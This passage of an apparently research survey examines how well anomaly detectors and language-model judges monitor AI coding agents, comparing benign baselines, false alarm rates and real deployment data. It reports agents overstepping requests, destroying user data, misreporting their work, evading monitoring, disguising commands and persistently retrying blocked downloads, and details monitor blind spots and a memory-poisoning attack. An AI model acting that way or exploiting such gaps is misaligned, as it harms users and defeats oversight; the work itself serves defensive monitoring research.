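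But relying on extreme counts also makes the detectors depend on the part of the baseline that is hardest to record. Only about 12 of the 1,225 benign sessions lie above the 99th percentile. An agent building a large piece of software might harmlessly start thousands of programs, and a baseline of tasks that mostly take seconds would make this look like an attack. The detectors probably use more than extreme counts, though. Secretly copying passwords need not produce many extra system calls, and the detectors still found it easily in the kernel view, so combinations of smaller differences must also help.

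AUC also doesn't show how many attacks a monitor catches when its false positive rate must stay low. On 1,871 sessions that used third-party tools, with familiar types of attack, XGBoost caught 92% of attacks at a false positive rate of 3.8%, and 86% when the rate was limited to 1%. Qwen caught 73% at a false positive rate of 7.3%, but less than 1% when the rate was limited to 5%, because it gave many sessions exactly the same score and no threshold could separate them.

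King and colleagues adapted the default rules of Falco, a widely used security monitor, and every session set off at least one rule, so an alert did not distinguish malicious sessions from benign ones. Claude Code routinely starts shells, opens system files that the rules list as sensitive, and writes hidden temporary files. Falco does not learn from a benign sample, but the people who wrote its rules based them on the normal activity of a server, which differs from that of an agent.

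#### Changing the agent

To test transfer, King and colleagues recorded 592 sessions of a different model, Mistral's Devstral 2, running in a small program they had written. They trained the detectors only on the Claude sessions, including examples of the attack family under test. Average AUC across five attack families was 0.998 for Qwen, 0.849 for Llama and 0.842 for XGBoost, but 0.662 for TabPFN.

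King and colleagues traced TabPFN's poor result to one measurement, the number of temporary files a session touched. Claude Code writes such files in every session, whereas the new program kept its results in memory and touched none in 57% of sessions. This is a clear case of baseline mismatch, because the detector's errors came from a difference in the software around the model that had no bearing on whether a session was harmful. XGBoost handled the same change better, so the effect of a mismatch depends on the detector's design as well as its baseline.

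King and colleagues report only AUC for the new agent, so their test shows that the ranking can carry over to a different agent, but not that an alarm threshold can. A threshold set on Claude Code could still produce many false alarms on the new agent. The 208 benign sessions also came from only seven prepared tasks, such as arithmetic, code review and looking up a setting, so they amount to far fewer than 208 independent trials.

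### A monitor for deployed agents

Google sells a monitor for agents that businesses run on its cloud service. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a system that reads logs of prompts, outputs and tool calls after the events, so it does not slow the agent down. It works in three layers:

1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models look for outliers and reduce the volume of ordinary sessions.
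2. A further analysis examines the flagged sessions, gives a verdict on each and explains it in words.
3. A detailed check covers individual tool calls and their parameters.

The second layer can dismiss a false alarm from the first, but an attack that the first layer misses may never reach the second. A mismatched baseline in the first layer could therefore let attacks go undetected.

Google Cloud customers must apply for access to the monitor and switch it on for each agent. They can enrol an agent only after it has produced log data. This may be because the first layer learns from each agent's own activity, which would reduce the mismatch, but the requirement could equally be a check that logging works. Google Cloud does not disclose the models' training data or give error rates, so the product's existence is not evidence that the approach works on real sessions.

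### Benign sources compared

The research projects all measured false positive rates on benign sessions from benchmarks or prepared tasks. These rates are estimates for similar sessions, and could be too low or too high for people using agents in their own work.

| System | Type | Benign sessions | Source of benign sessions | Results on real users' ordinary sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
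| TraceAegis | Anomaly monitor | 2,600 | Tasks written by the researchers for two agents | None |
| Trajectory Guard | Anomaly monitor, with a threshold tuned on artificial anomalies | 7,767 | Two research collections | None |
| TrajAD | Supervised classifier | 31,742 | Filtered benchmark solutions | None |
| Content-aware detector | Supervised classifier | 1,939 | Three research collections | None |
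| ACE | Mostly supervised classifiers | 1,225, plus 208 for the second agent | Prepared prompts in fresh containers | None |
| Google's Agent Anomaly Detection | Outlier detection followed by further analysis | Not stated | Not stated | None published in its overview |

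## How deployed agents behave compared with agents on set tasks

An agent on a set task has one clear job and nobody to interrupt it. People who use agents at work ask vague questions, change their minds and object to what the agent has done. Several large collections published in 2026 record these interactions, but nearly all cover coding agents, so they offer little evidence about agents that handle purchases or customer enquiries.

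### Requests that benchmarks leave out

SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark for coding agents, gives the agent a detailed description of one problem and tests the code it produces. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) compared SWE-Bench Pro's tasks with 4,782 sessions in which JetBrains software engineers used an agent inside the company's programming tools. A language model sorted the requests into 16 types.

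New features and bug fixes made up 93.8% of the benchmark's tasks. They were also the most common requests in the JetBrains sessions, but accounted for only 18.9% and 25.9%. The engineers also asked the agent to explain code, plan a change, review work or run a command, and they often switched between these within a session. In *SWE-chat*, which now holds almost 18,000 sessions, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18.2% of prompts), ahead of creating new code (12.1%).

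Slinko and colleagues measure the gap by comparing how often each type of request occurs in real use (P) and in a benchmark (Q). Their similarity score is

S = 1 − ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) − ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two shares of type i and mᵢ is their average. The score is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if no type occurs in both. With only two types, "feature or fix" and "everything else", the shares are roughly 45% and 55% in the JetBrains sessions and 94% and 6% in the benchmark, which gives a score of 0.77. The full measure also compares the number of messages per session and the order in which types follow one another. It covers only what users ask for, and a monitor's developers would need a similar comparison of tool calls.

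A baseline built from realistic tasks can still be unrepresentative if deployed agents receive those tasks differently. Slinko and colleagues split 700 benchmark tasks into three messages each, keeping every requirement, and gave them to four models. The cost of running the agents roughly doubled, but the share of tasks they solved showed no stable change. Cost is only a rough guide to activity, because longer conversations also cost more to process. Still, a baseline of single, complete requests probably misses some of what agents do when users give their requirements gradually.

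### Longer sessions, failures and corrections

The broadest sample comes from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users from the first week of June 2026. The median session had 13 tool calls, the average was 44, and a tenth of sessions had more than 111. Even the median session is longer than the average session TraceAegis learned from, and is probably long enough to reduce Trajectory Guard's precision.

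Deployed agents also go through long runs of failures and retries, which appeared in about 9% of Copilot turns. A turn covers everything from a user's message to the agent's final reply. In one example, the agent built a program, read the errors, tried a command that failed, edited a file and built the program again. The median turn of this kind involved 36 calls to the language model, compared with 9 for the most common kind, which consisted mainly of reading code. TrajAD, which treats loops as anomalies, would probably flag many of these turns.

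Activity in Copilot sessions also varied by day of the week, averaging about 23 to 29 tool calls on weekdays and 28 to 34 at weekends. A monitor's baseline from Monday to Friday would therefore differ slightly from Saturday's activity, even if nobody had changed the agent.

*SWE-chat* records tool calls in more detail. Of its 1,996,558 calls, about 46% were shell commands, 15% read files and 14% edited them. Only 1.6% ran network programs such as ssh, curl and scp, which can fetch data or send it elsewhere, but that is still 31,556 calls, or nearly two per session on average. The category also includes nmap, which scans networks, and an attacker might use the same programs.

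Users often interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work. In the Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the collection, they interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7% by correcting a misunderstanding, rejecting the work or reporting that it had failed. The pushback figure is approximate, because a small language model identified the pushback and agreed with human labels in only 79 of 100 test cases. But even if the true figure were much lower, these sessions would still differ greatly from set tasks, in which nobody tells the agent to undo its last change or take a different approach.

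### Actions nobody requested

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such objections in 20,574 real sessions. A language model picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or complained, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers accepted 93% of a sample of 200.

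An episode could have more than one label. Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38.3% of episodes, misreported their own work in 22.6%, and went beyond the request in 10.2%. The last group, about 1,640 episodes, took two main forms:

- The agent treated a question as permission to act. One developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format of the whole presentation. The developer had wanted landscape all along.
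- The agent treated a small task as permission for a larger one, for example by adding infrastructure or changing a program's architecture.

Some violations of instructions were more serious. One developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. According to the developer, the agent's changes to the cloud configuration destroyed existing user data, and a later change would have deleted the accounts again. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In about 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. These figures are uncertain because two human annotators agreed on severity in only 71% of a sample.

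These counts leave out unrequested actions that drew no complaint. The second pass discarded about 2,060 candidate episodes in which the model had flagged an unrequested action but the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. That is more than the number Tang and colleagues counted as going beyond the request, even though their instructions told the model to ignore such cases. Developers may therefore object to fewer than half of agents' unrequested actions. Some developers who did not object may have undone the change themselves, but others presumably accepted it, and a baseline of benign activity needs to include those accepted actions.

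Whether the remaining episodes belong in a benign baseline depends on what the monitor is for. An alarm about an unwanted slide format is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to catch intruders. But a monitor meant to catch harmful behaviour by the agent itself should raise an alarm when the agent deletes user accounts, and training on that session could teach it to treat the deletion as normal. *SWE-chat* also cites an analysis that found severe evasion of monitoring or review by agents in 1.9% of its sessions, so developers can't assume that a session is harmless just because a real user started it.

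### Real collections differ from one another

Slinko and colleagues applied their classifier to 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections: SWE-chat; one from SpecStory, a tool that exports conversations with coding agents; and DataClaw, which contains sessions shared by users. Only 33% of the JetBrains sessions had three or more user messages, compared with 52% for SpecStory, 59% for DataClaw and 70% for SWE-chat.

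The requests in these longer sessions also differed. SpecStory was closest to JetBrains but had more planning requests. DataClaw consisted largely of short requests to run something, while SWE-chat had many requests for both planning and running commands. Slinko and colleagues conclude that none of the collections is the ground truth. Their comparison of request types is only qualitative. They had no human-labelled test set for the classifier, but the differences in session length don't depend on the classifier.

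The number of tool calls per session also varies. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers, including their own daily work. These sessions averaged 101 tool calls, and the longest 1% had more than 1,400. The average in SWE-chat is about 111, compared with 44 for Copilot. The tools may define a session differently, but a monitor that scores whole sessions would still have to handle these different counts.

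Each collection also leaves out particular users or information:

| Collection | Source of sessions | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-chat | Developers who chose to log their sessions with a tool from the company Entire.io | Public repositories only; about 16% of sessions come from Entire.io's own repository |
| Tang and colleagues | Public SpecStory exports and 5,785 sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat | Public repositories and early adopters; overlaps with SWE-chat |
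| Slinko and colleagues | Everyday users of JetBrains tools | One company's products; only the users' messages |
| Liu, Qiu and colleagues | Copilot usage data | United States only; two code editors; no prompts or tool arguments |
| TraceLab | The researchers' and other developers' own logs | 43 people, mostly doing research work; the public version omits message and tool text |

Gaps in these datasets can affect both false alarms and missed detections. SWE-chat lacks sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work, because the logging tool saves a session only when the developer commits code. Those sessions may contain the strangest harmless behaviour. If so, a threshold set on SWE-chat would be too low and cause extra false alarms. The Copilot data cover far more people but omit tool arguments, so they don't show what a shell command did.

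A large number of sessions can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Tang and colleagues found that a session had a problem 52% of the time when the previous session in the same repository had one, compared with 34% when it did not. Sessions from the same project are therefore not the independent trials that the rule of three requires.

Even a single collection of agent sessions can change quickly. Between the April and September 2026 releases of SWE-chat, Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, and the share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44% to 59%. Some of this may reflect new contributors, since the number of repositories more than tripled. Either way, the older release would be a poor baseline for the newer sessions.

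Slinko and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders choose a particular group of users and measure what those users do. The same advice applies to a monitor, which only has to be calibrated to what is normal where it will run. Data from another company's agents may help developers design the monitor but can't show that its threshold will suit a new workplace.

### Ordinary work that sets off security alarms

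Coding agents already run on computers with host intrusion detectors. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, describes a week of alarms from June 2026 on customers' Windows computers. Sophos looked at activity started by agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and counted affected machines rather than events.

Among rules that block an action, 56.2% of the alarms concerned access to credentials such as saved passwords. Another 28.8% concerned the way an agent ran a program or command. A further 4.1% involved programs that few other computers had run, none of which appeared malicious. Four rules accounted for the credential alarms:

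| Rule | Share of credential alarms | Smallest count that fits | Activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creds_3b | 42.6% | 20 | Decrypting credentials saved in a browser |
| Creds_6a | 36.2% | 17 | Access to credentials by Python programs |
| Creds_2e | 12.8% | 6 | Not described |
| Creds_2d | 8.5% | 4 | Access to credentials by Python programs |

Sophos published percentages but no counts. The smallest total that produces all four percentages is 47, and the smallest that produces the shares by category is 73. Larger totals are possible, but the close fit suggests that the percentages describe dozens of machines rather than thousands. Sophos also doesn't say how many computers ran agents without setting off an alarm, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from these figures.

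An add-on called GStack lets an agent control a web browser, partly by decrypting the browser's saved data. This triggered a rule because password thieves do the same thing. Sophos considers this case almost certainly harmless but thinks the alert was justified.

In another case, Codex tried to download Python from its official website using certutil, a Windows tool that attackers often misuse for downloads, and a rule blocked the attempt. Codex tried several variations over ten minutes and then switched to a second tool, bitsadmin, which another rule blocked. Sophos's analysts had associated this kind of persistence with human attackers, because a simple malicious script doesn't change its approach when blocked.

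In one case that was not clearly harmless, Cursor tried to add a script to the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not determine what the script was for. Sophos sells the protection it was assessing, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents create a security problem and that its rules work as designed. It describes the data as a first look and says that normal activity has not yet changed much.

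These alarms show that agents doing ordinary work perform actions that used to be strong signs of an intruder. The alarms came from fixed rules, though, so they don't test a monitor with a learned baseline. A baseline recorded from office workers before they had agents would probably lack many of these actions, and a monitor trained on it would raise false alarms. If the developers added the agents' activity to the baseline, the monitor might stop detecting real password theft.

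Exceptions to fixed rules carry a similar risk. The Hacker News suggests relaxing some noisy rules for programs that a known agent starts, but keeping those that protect credentials. If an attacker took control of the agent through hidden instructions, any exception would also cover the attacker's commands, because the agent would be starting them.

A case from Elastic, another security company, shows how hard it can be to decide whether an alarm is false. In July 2026, commands run under Claude Code on a developer's Mac sent a username and password to a temporary web address. They also opened a tunnel that made a program on the Mac reachable from the internet, and set up background tasks to keep it open. This activity triggered several of Elastic's rules.

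Elastic's analysts reconstructed several days of activity and left two explanations open. The commands fit an intrusion, but they also fit the developer using Claude Code to manage a private dashboard from elsewhere. An organisation collecting a benign baseline from its own computers would have to decide whether to include such a session, and would risk either contaminating the baseline with an intrusion or leaving out harmless work.

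## How agent monitors perform on real benign sessions

The Sophos alarms give no false positive rate, and few developers have published one for an agent monitor in real use. Some of the most relevant figures come from Uber, Anthropic and OpenAI. All three use language-model judges, which do not learn a baseline from benign sessions. Two classifiers that learned from labelled sessions have much worse published rates, but their developers measured them on set tasks and artificial logs.

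### Uber's monitor on two benchmarks

Uber monitors the coding agents on its employees' laptops with a system called ADR (Agentic AI Detection and Response), which Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *ADR*. Every hour, a program on each laptop reads the local records of Cursor, Claude Code and Cline, and reconstructs each session from the prompts, the agent's reasoning and the tool calls. GPT-4o quickly checks the session and dismisses it if it looks clearly harmless. Otherwise Claude Sonnet 4 investigates, and can look up a tool's source code, known methods of attack and company policies.

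Neither model learns from a sample of harmless sessions. But Li and colleagues test every prompt or model change on two benchmarks before deploying it, so harmless benchmark tasks can still influence which version Uber uses.

They built one of the benchmarks, ADR-Bench, themselves. It has 260 benign tasks and 42 malicious ones. Many of the tasks are adaptations from earlier collections such as RAS-Eval, and GPT-4 wrote new benign tasks by varying existing ones. The researchers drew on Uber's security experience to make the tasks realistic, but this is still scripted activity. They also ran three other monitors on it:

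| Monitor | How it decides | Benign tasks flagged (of 260) | Attacks caught (of 42) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADR | Two language models in sequence | 0 | 28 |
| GuardAgent | A language model checks actions against 47 written policies | 30 | 9 |
| ALRPHFS | Comparison with 301 attack patterns, with a language model for unclear cases | 34 | 17 |
| LlamaFirewall | A prompt classifier and fixed rules | 40 | 8 |

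ADR raised no false alarms, though it missed a third of the attacks. Neither ADR nor GuardAgent learns a benign baseline, but GuardAgent flagged 11.5% of the benign tasks, so doing without a baseline doesn't guarantee few false alarms. The comparison may favour ADR, since its developers designed the benchmark and adapted the other monitors to run on it.

The second benchmark, AgentDojo, tests whether agents follow instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other data. ADR detected all 38 attacks there but also flagged 3 of 55 benign tasks (5.5%). If its false positive rate were the same on both benchmarks, all three false alarms would fall among the AgentDojo tasks only about 1 time in 200. The false positive rate therefore probably depends on where the benign tasks come from, even though ADR learned from neither set.

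### From no false alarms to 49% false alerts

Uber has run ADR for over ten months on more than 7,200 computers, and it now processes over 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts who reviewed its alerts labelled 34% of them true, 17% true but not malicious, and 49% false. The true but non-malicious alerts came mainly from Uber's own security testers imitating attackers.

ADR's 0% on the benchmark and 49% in deployment are not directly comparable, because the first is a false positive rate and the second is a share of alerts. That share depends on the false positive rate and also on how many sessions warranted an alert. Attacks make up 14% of the tasks in ADR-Bench, a far higher share than any company would expect among its employees' sessions.

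Both figures could be right. Suppose 50 of 10,000 daily sessions should trigger an alert and ADR catches two-thirds of them, as it did on its own benchmark. If it raises about 33 correct alerts and 32 false ones, 49% of its alerts are false, but its false positive rate is only 0.3%.

The benchmark result is compatible with a rate that low. By the rule of three, no alarms in 260 tasks is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 1.2%, or about 115 false alarms a day at 10,000 sessions. If those made up 49% of all alerts, analysts would receive about 235 alerts a day. The deployment results would contradict the benchmark only if there were more alerts than that. Li and colleagues don't report the number of alerts, though they say that alerts about exposed passwords and access keys soon became too numerous to review by hand.

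This limit also assumes that Uber's employees give their agents the same kinds of task as the benchmark, which is doubtful. The false alerts came largely from complicated sessions, such as those where an agent analysed a large codebase. A benchmark task averages 28.5 tool calls, compared with 44 for a GitHub Copilot session and about 111 for a SWE-chat session. Although scripted tasks can't skew what ADR treats as normal through training, testing on them can mislead its developers about how often it will raise false alarms.

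Li and colleagues argue that many of the alerts labelled false were cautious referrals of complex sessions rather than false positives in the benchmark's sense. The distinction makes little difference to the analyst, who has to read the session either way.

The deployment data don't show how many attacks ADR missed, because the analysts labelled only sessions it had flagged. ADR detected a staged attack in an internal exercise and a re-creation of a published attack that hides instructions in a work ticket. Two staged attacks are too few to establish a miss rate.

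Uber also has a rule-based filter that blocks prompts containing passwords or access keys, which it recognises by fixed patterns and by how random a string looks. Across hundreds of thousands of sessions, the filter flagged 212 distinct strings as credentials, and 206 were real. Its 97% precision is far better than ADR's, but its task is much narrower. The figure does not account for credentials the filter missed.

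### A classifier that learned from failed attacks

A false positive rate can also mislead if the developer measured it on the wrong sessions. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) corrects such an error in an earlier version of the paper. The detector it studies looks for memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants an instruction, such as a rule to send project summaries to an outside address, in a document. The agent saves the rule in its long-term memory, then recalls it in a later session and emails the data to the attacker.

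The detector is a collection of decision trees that uses 19 measurements of a session's tool calls, such as how often the agent recalled a stored fact and whether it did so before sending a message. Leong trained it on 2,520 sessions that all involved an attack. The agent sent the data out in 1,919 of them and did not in the other 601, for example because a defence blocked it.

The classifier's examples of harmless behaviour were those 601 failed attacks, with no ordinary sessions among them. The first published false positive rate also came from failed attacks, so it measured how often the detector mistook a failed attack for a successful one. Operators need to know how often it flags ordinary sessions.

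The detector's AUC on these sessions was 0.99, but the task was easy. The 19 measurements took only 22 distinct combinations of values, and a lookup table of those combinations did as well as the detector.

Leong then tested the detector on 4,160 sessions without attacks, with agents running on 13 language models. Each agent had up to five harmless facts in its memory, such as a meeting time or a deadline, and had to email its team an update. In half of the sessions, the agent had to consult its memory first. The detector flagged every session in which the agent recalled a fact before sending a message, and no others. Its false positive rate was 57.6% when recall was required and 24.7% when it was optional.

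The rate therefore depended on the habits of the model behind the agent:

| Usual behaviour | Models | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalls a fact, then sends | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76–100% |
| Sends without recalling | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini | 0% |

A company could measure no false alarms with GPT-4.1, then find that the detector flags most of its agent's emails after a switch to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same model can also behave differently when its tools change. When Leong replaced GPT-4.1's tool for looking up facts by name with a search tool, the model searched its memory before sending email in 33 of 40 harmless sessions.

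The new tool also caused missed attacks. The trained classifier had no measurement for the search tool's name, and it caught none of 38 successful attacks on GPT-4.1 agents. After Leong relabelled each search as a recall, the classifier caught 33 of them. This difference between the training sessions and the new ones therefore led to false alarms or missed attacks, depending on whether the searches had been relabelled.

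Ordinary sessions would have exposed the false alarms sooner, but training the classifier on those sessions would not have solved the problem. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails its team makes the same calls in the same order as an agent that looks up a planted rule and emails an attacker. With these measurements, the classifier can't stop flagging the deadline email without also missing the data theft.

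Leong tried to separate the two by checking whether the recipient was outside the organisation. On harmless tasks that involved writing to clients, suppliers or auditors, this check flagged all 129 emails the agents sent. A check that required both an outside recipient and a recalled fact still flagged 58 (45%).

Leong now concludes that the detector is unsuitable for use on its own. If one session in a hundred were an attack, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct, even at the lower false positive rate of 24.7%. However, these harmless sessions were still set tasks, and requiring recall in half of them directly affected the result, so neither 24.7% nor 57.6% is an estimate of the rate for deployed agents.

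### Checking the 66.7% figure

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites a detector that was trained on 35,000 synthetic session logs and had a false positive rate of 66.7% on benign data. The original study of that detector offers much weaker evidence than this rate suggests for the claim that monitors trained on artificial activity fail on ordinary sessions.

The rate comes from only 15 benign logs. Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, reports that the detector labeled ten of them malicious, which gives the rate a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 85%. It labeled the other five "suspicious", so it cleared none of the benign logs. It labeled nine of 15 malicious logs malicious, a smaller share than for the benign logs. The test therefore gives no sign that the detector could distinguish attacks from ordinary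 work.

The logs also didn't come from deployed agents. One passage of the study refers to real workflow logs, but Del Rosario lists evaluation on synthetic logs among its limitations. Because both the training and test data were artificial, the result can't show how a monitor trained on scripted sessions performs on real ones.

The size of the training set also overstates how much data the detector was trained on. Del Rosario made the detector by further training a language model on examples from a collection of 80,851, which included 35,026 synthetic logs. The main training run covered only about 15% of the collection. If the run drew examples at random, it included roughly 5,000 of the synthetic logs.

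Del Rosario attributes the false alarms to a shortage of harmless examples and estimates that about 90% of the training data concerned attacks. In one harmless log, an agent queried a database, produced a PDF report and emailed it, and the detector classified this as data theft. Adding a reminder that most business workflows are harmless and a worked example of each kind did not change the error rates.

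The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require retraining the detector on balanced data, which Del Rosario proposes as future work. Having too few harmless examples is also a different problem from having plenty that all come from scripts.

*Parallax* (2026) gives a clearer example of a mismatch. It describes a system that screens an agent's actions before they run, partly with a classifier trained to recognise malicious instructions in text. When the classifier checked every type of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 harmless ones. The classifier caused 14 of these errors by mistaking the contents of files, emails and web requests for malicious instructions. When the system sent the troublesome types of action to a different check, it blocked none of the 50. But the researchers chose these actions themselves, and zero errors in 50 is still consistent with a false positive rate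 as high as about 6%.

### Anthropic's auto mode on employees' tool calls

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Claude Code. In its auto mode, a classifier decides whether the agent may take an action, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier is a language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a prompt that sets out what to block and allow. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results.

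The judge works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it considers the same information again and reasons through the decision. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| Stage | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Missed, of 52 real overreaching actions | Missed, of 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
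| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The false positive rate of 0.4% was measured on real work rather than scripted activity, because the 10,000 calls came from Anthropic employees using Claude Code. The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also multiplied the miss rate by about 2.6 for the real overreaching actions and about 3.2 for the synthetic thefts. A judge without a learned baseline therefore trades false alarms against misses, just as a monitor with an adjustable threshold does.

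In the 52 overreaching actions, the agent went beyond what the user wanted. An employee had refused the action, or someone had flagged it later. The judge missed these about three times as often as it missed the synthetic thefts. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. It probably makes that mistake less often with synthetic thefts, because the user hasn't asked for anything like them.

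A developer who tested the judge only on synthetic attacks would therefore have been too optimistic about real overreach. But the two sets differ in the type of harm as well as in their source, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using synthetic data. The real set also has only 52 actions, so the measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic used this set to tune the first stage, and the set contains only actions that somebody noticed, so the miss rate on new or less obvious overreach could be higher.

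*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. On the 160 actions that its classifier assessed, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false positive rate was 31.9%.

#### What 0.4% means for a session

At an error rate of 0.4% per tool call, a session of 44 calls, the Copilot average, would have a 16% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent. The real figure is probably lower because false alarms tend to cluster in certain sessions and auto mode allows routine actions, such as reading files, without consulting the judge.

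Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included at least one block. This figure counts both correct and wrongful blocks, so it is a rough upper limit on the share of Gusto's sessions with a wrongful block.

Precision may also be low. If one call in 10,000 were harmful, the judge would make about 40 wrongful blocks for every correct one. Wrongful blocks matter less here than they would at Uber, where an analyst has to read each alert. In auto mode, a block goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. Claude Code asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

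The 10,000 calls all come from the company that makes the agent. Its employees may give clearer instructions than most users, or do less varied work. Other organisations can specify which websites, storage and code repositories the judge should trust, and leaving out a legitimate service could cause more false alarms. The figure is good evidence that a judge can raise few false alarms on real activity, but weaker evidence about the rate in, say, a bank.

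#### Later tests of missed actions

In the later post, Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused the agent's actions in a test environment. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, also inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the judge, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as miss rates on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the judge's weaknesses.

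### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI uses a language model to monitor its employees' coding agents for misbehaviour. When the company described the system, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning. It covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and human reviewers received the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

The monitor found agents that disguised commands to evade monitoring, tried to upload files to the public internet, or called other copies of themselves to avoid a restriction. It also flagged everything that employees had reported independently, but this is a weak test for missed misbehaviour because employees can report only what they notice. The results also don't include a false positive rate, so they show that a judge can monitor nearly all of a large company's agent traffic, but not how accurately it does so.

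Some of the sessions would have been hard to anticipate when writing a script. In one, an automated process sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time. The agent eventually began writing messages that looked like orders from an angry user, including one to delete the computer's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. Whether an alarm about this session counts as correct depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect harmful intentions or any dangerous output.

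OpenAI has also released a judge for customers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or refuses actions that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tries to take outside its sandbox. Most actions stay inside the sandbox and need no review. OpenAI says the judge approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. Even if every refusal were a mistake, its false positive rate on reviewed actions would be about 1%. That upper bound isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because actions that leave a sandbox are probably riskier than the average tool call.

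## Whether the argument from computer users carries over to AI agents

Carrying the results from host detectors over to agents takes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scripted benign activity is narrower than real activity.
2. A monitor's errors depend on its benign sample.
3. Before deployment, developers can collect only scripted agent activity.
4. So the monitor will err on deployed agents.

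Every monitor makes some errors, so the conclusion matters only if it means that monitors make more errors than developers expected from testing. The premises don't establish how many more errors there would be, or what kind.

### Whether agents are more regular than people

The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from people. Agents may behave less variably, in which case a script would leave out less of what they do. In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a conference talk in March 2026, Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang described a monitor that the software company Salesforce runs on its customers' agents. According to a summary of the talk, Rittinghouse argued that an agent's logic is more constrained and predictable than human behaviour, so a baseline for each agent gives far fewer false alarms than a baseline for each user alone.

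The monitor keeps separate baselines for the user, the agent and the customer's organisation, and combines the departures from all three. It tracks how the agent uses data, such as how often it queries a database, what share of the records it reads, and whether agents normally touch those fields. It never reads the prompts. It produces fewer than 30 alerts that need investigation from about 1.8 million prompts a day, sent to more than 12,000 agents. Even if all of those alerts were false, the rate would be less than one false alarm per 60,000 prompts.

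However, the team tunes the monitor towards a chosen number of alerts, so the low number partly reflects that choice, and the summary gives no miss rate to compare it with. The talk also gives little support for using a scripted baseline. Salesforce's customers build their own agents, no two of which behave alike. An agent may be very regular, but the monitor learns its regularities from its real activity after deployment. Rittinghouse and Huang warn of extra noise during an agent's first 14 days.

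Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured regularity more directly by giving six models the same 19 tasks ten times each. One score compares the order of tools in two runs:

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence)

If one run looks up a contact, checks the calendar and creates an event, and another skips the calendar, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A second score is the share of distinct argument name–value pairs that appear in both runs. If both runs create an event with the same date and time but different titles, they share two of the four distinct pairs, so the score is 0.5.

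The average score was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments, falling to 0.79 and 0.52 on deliberately vague requests. These agents are fairly regular, but the conditions favoured regularity because the simulated tools always gave the same answer and even the hard tasks averaged only three calls. Yagubyan didn't test people, so the scores can't show that agents are more regular than people.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) gives Rittinghouse better support. It trained classifiers to recognise coding agents by their actions, and the classifiers' accuracy changed by only 0.007 on tasks they had not trained on. An agent therefore has a style that carries over between tasks, and a set of test tasks can capture it.

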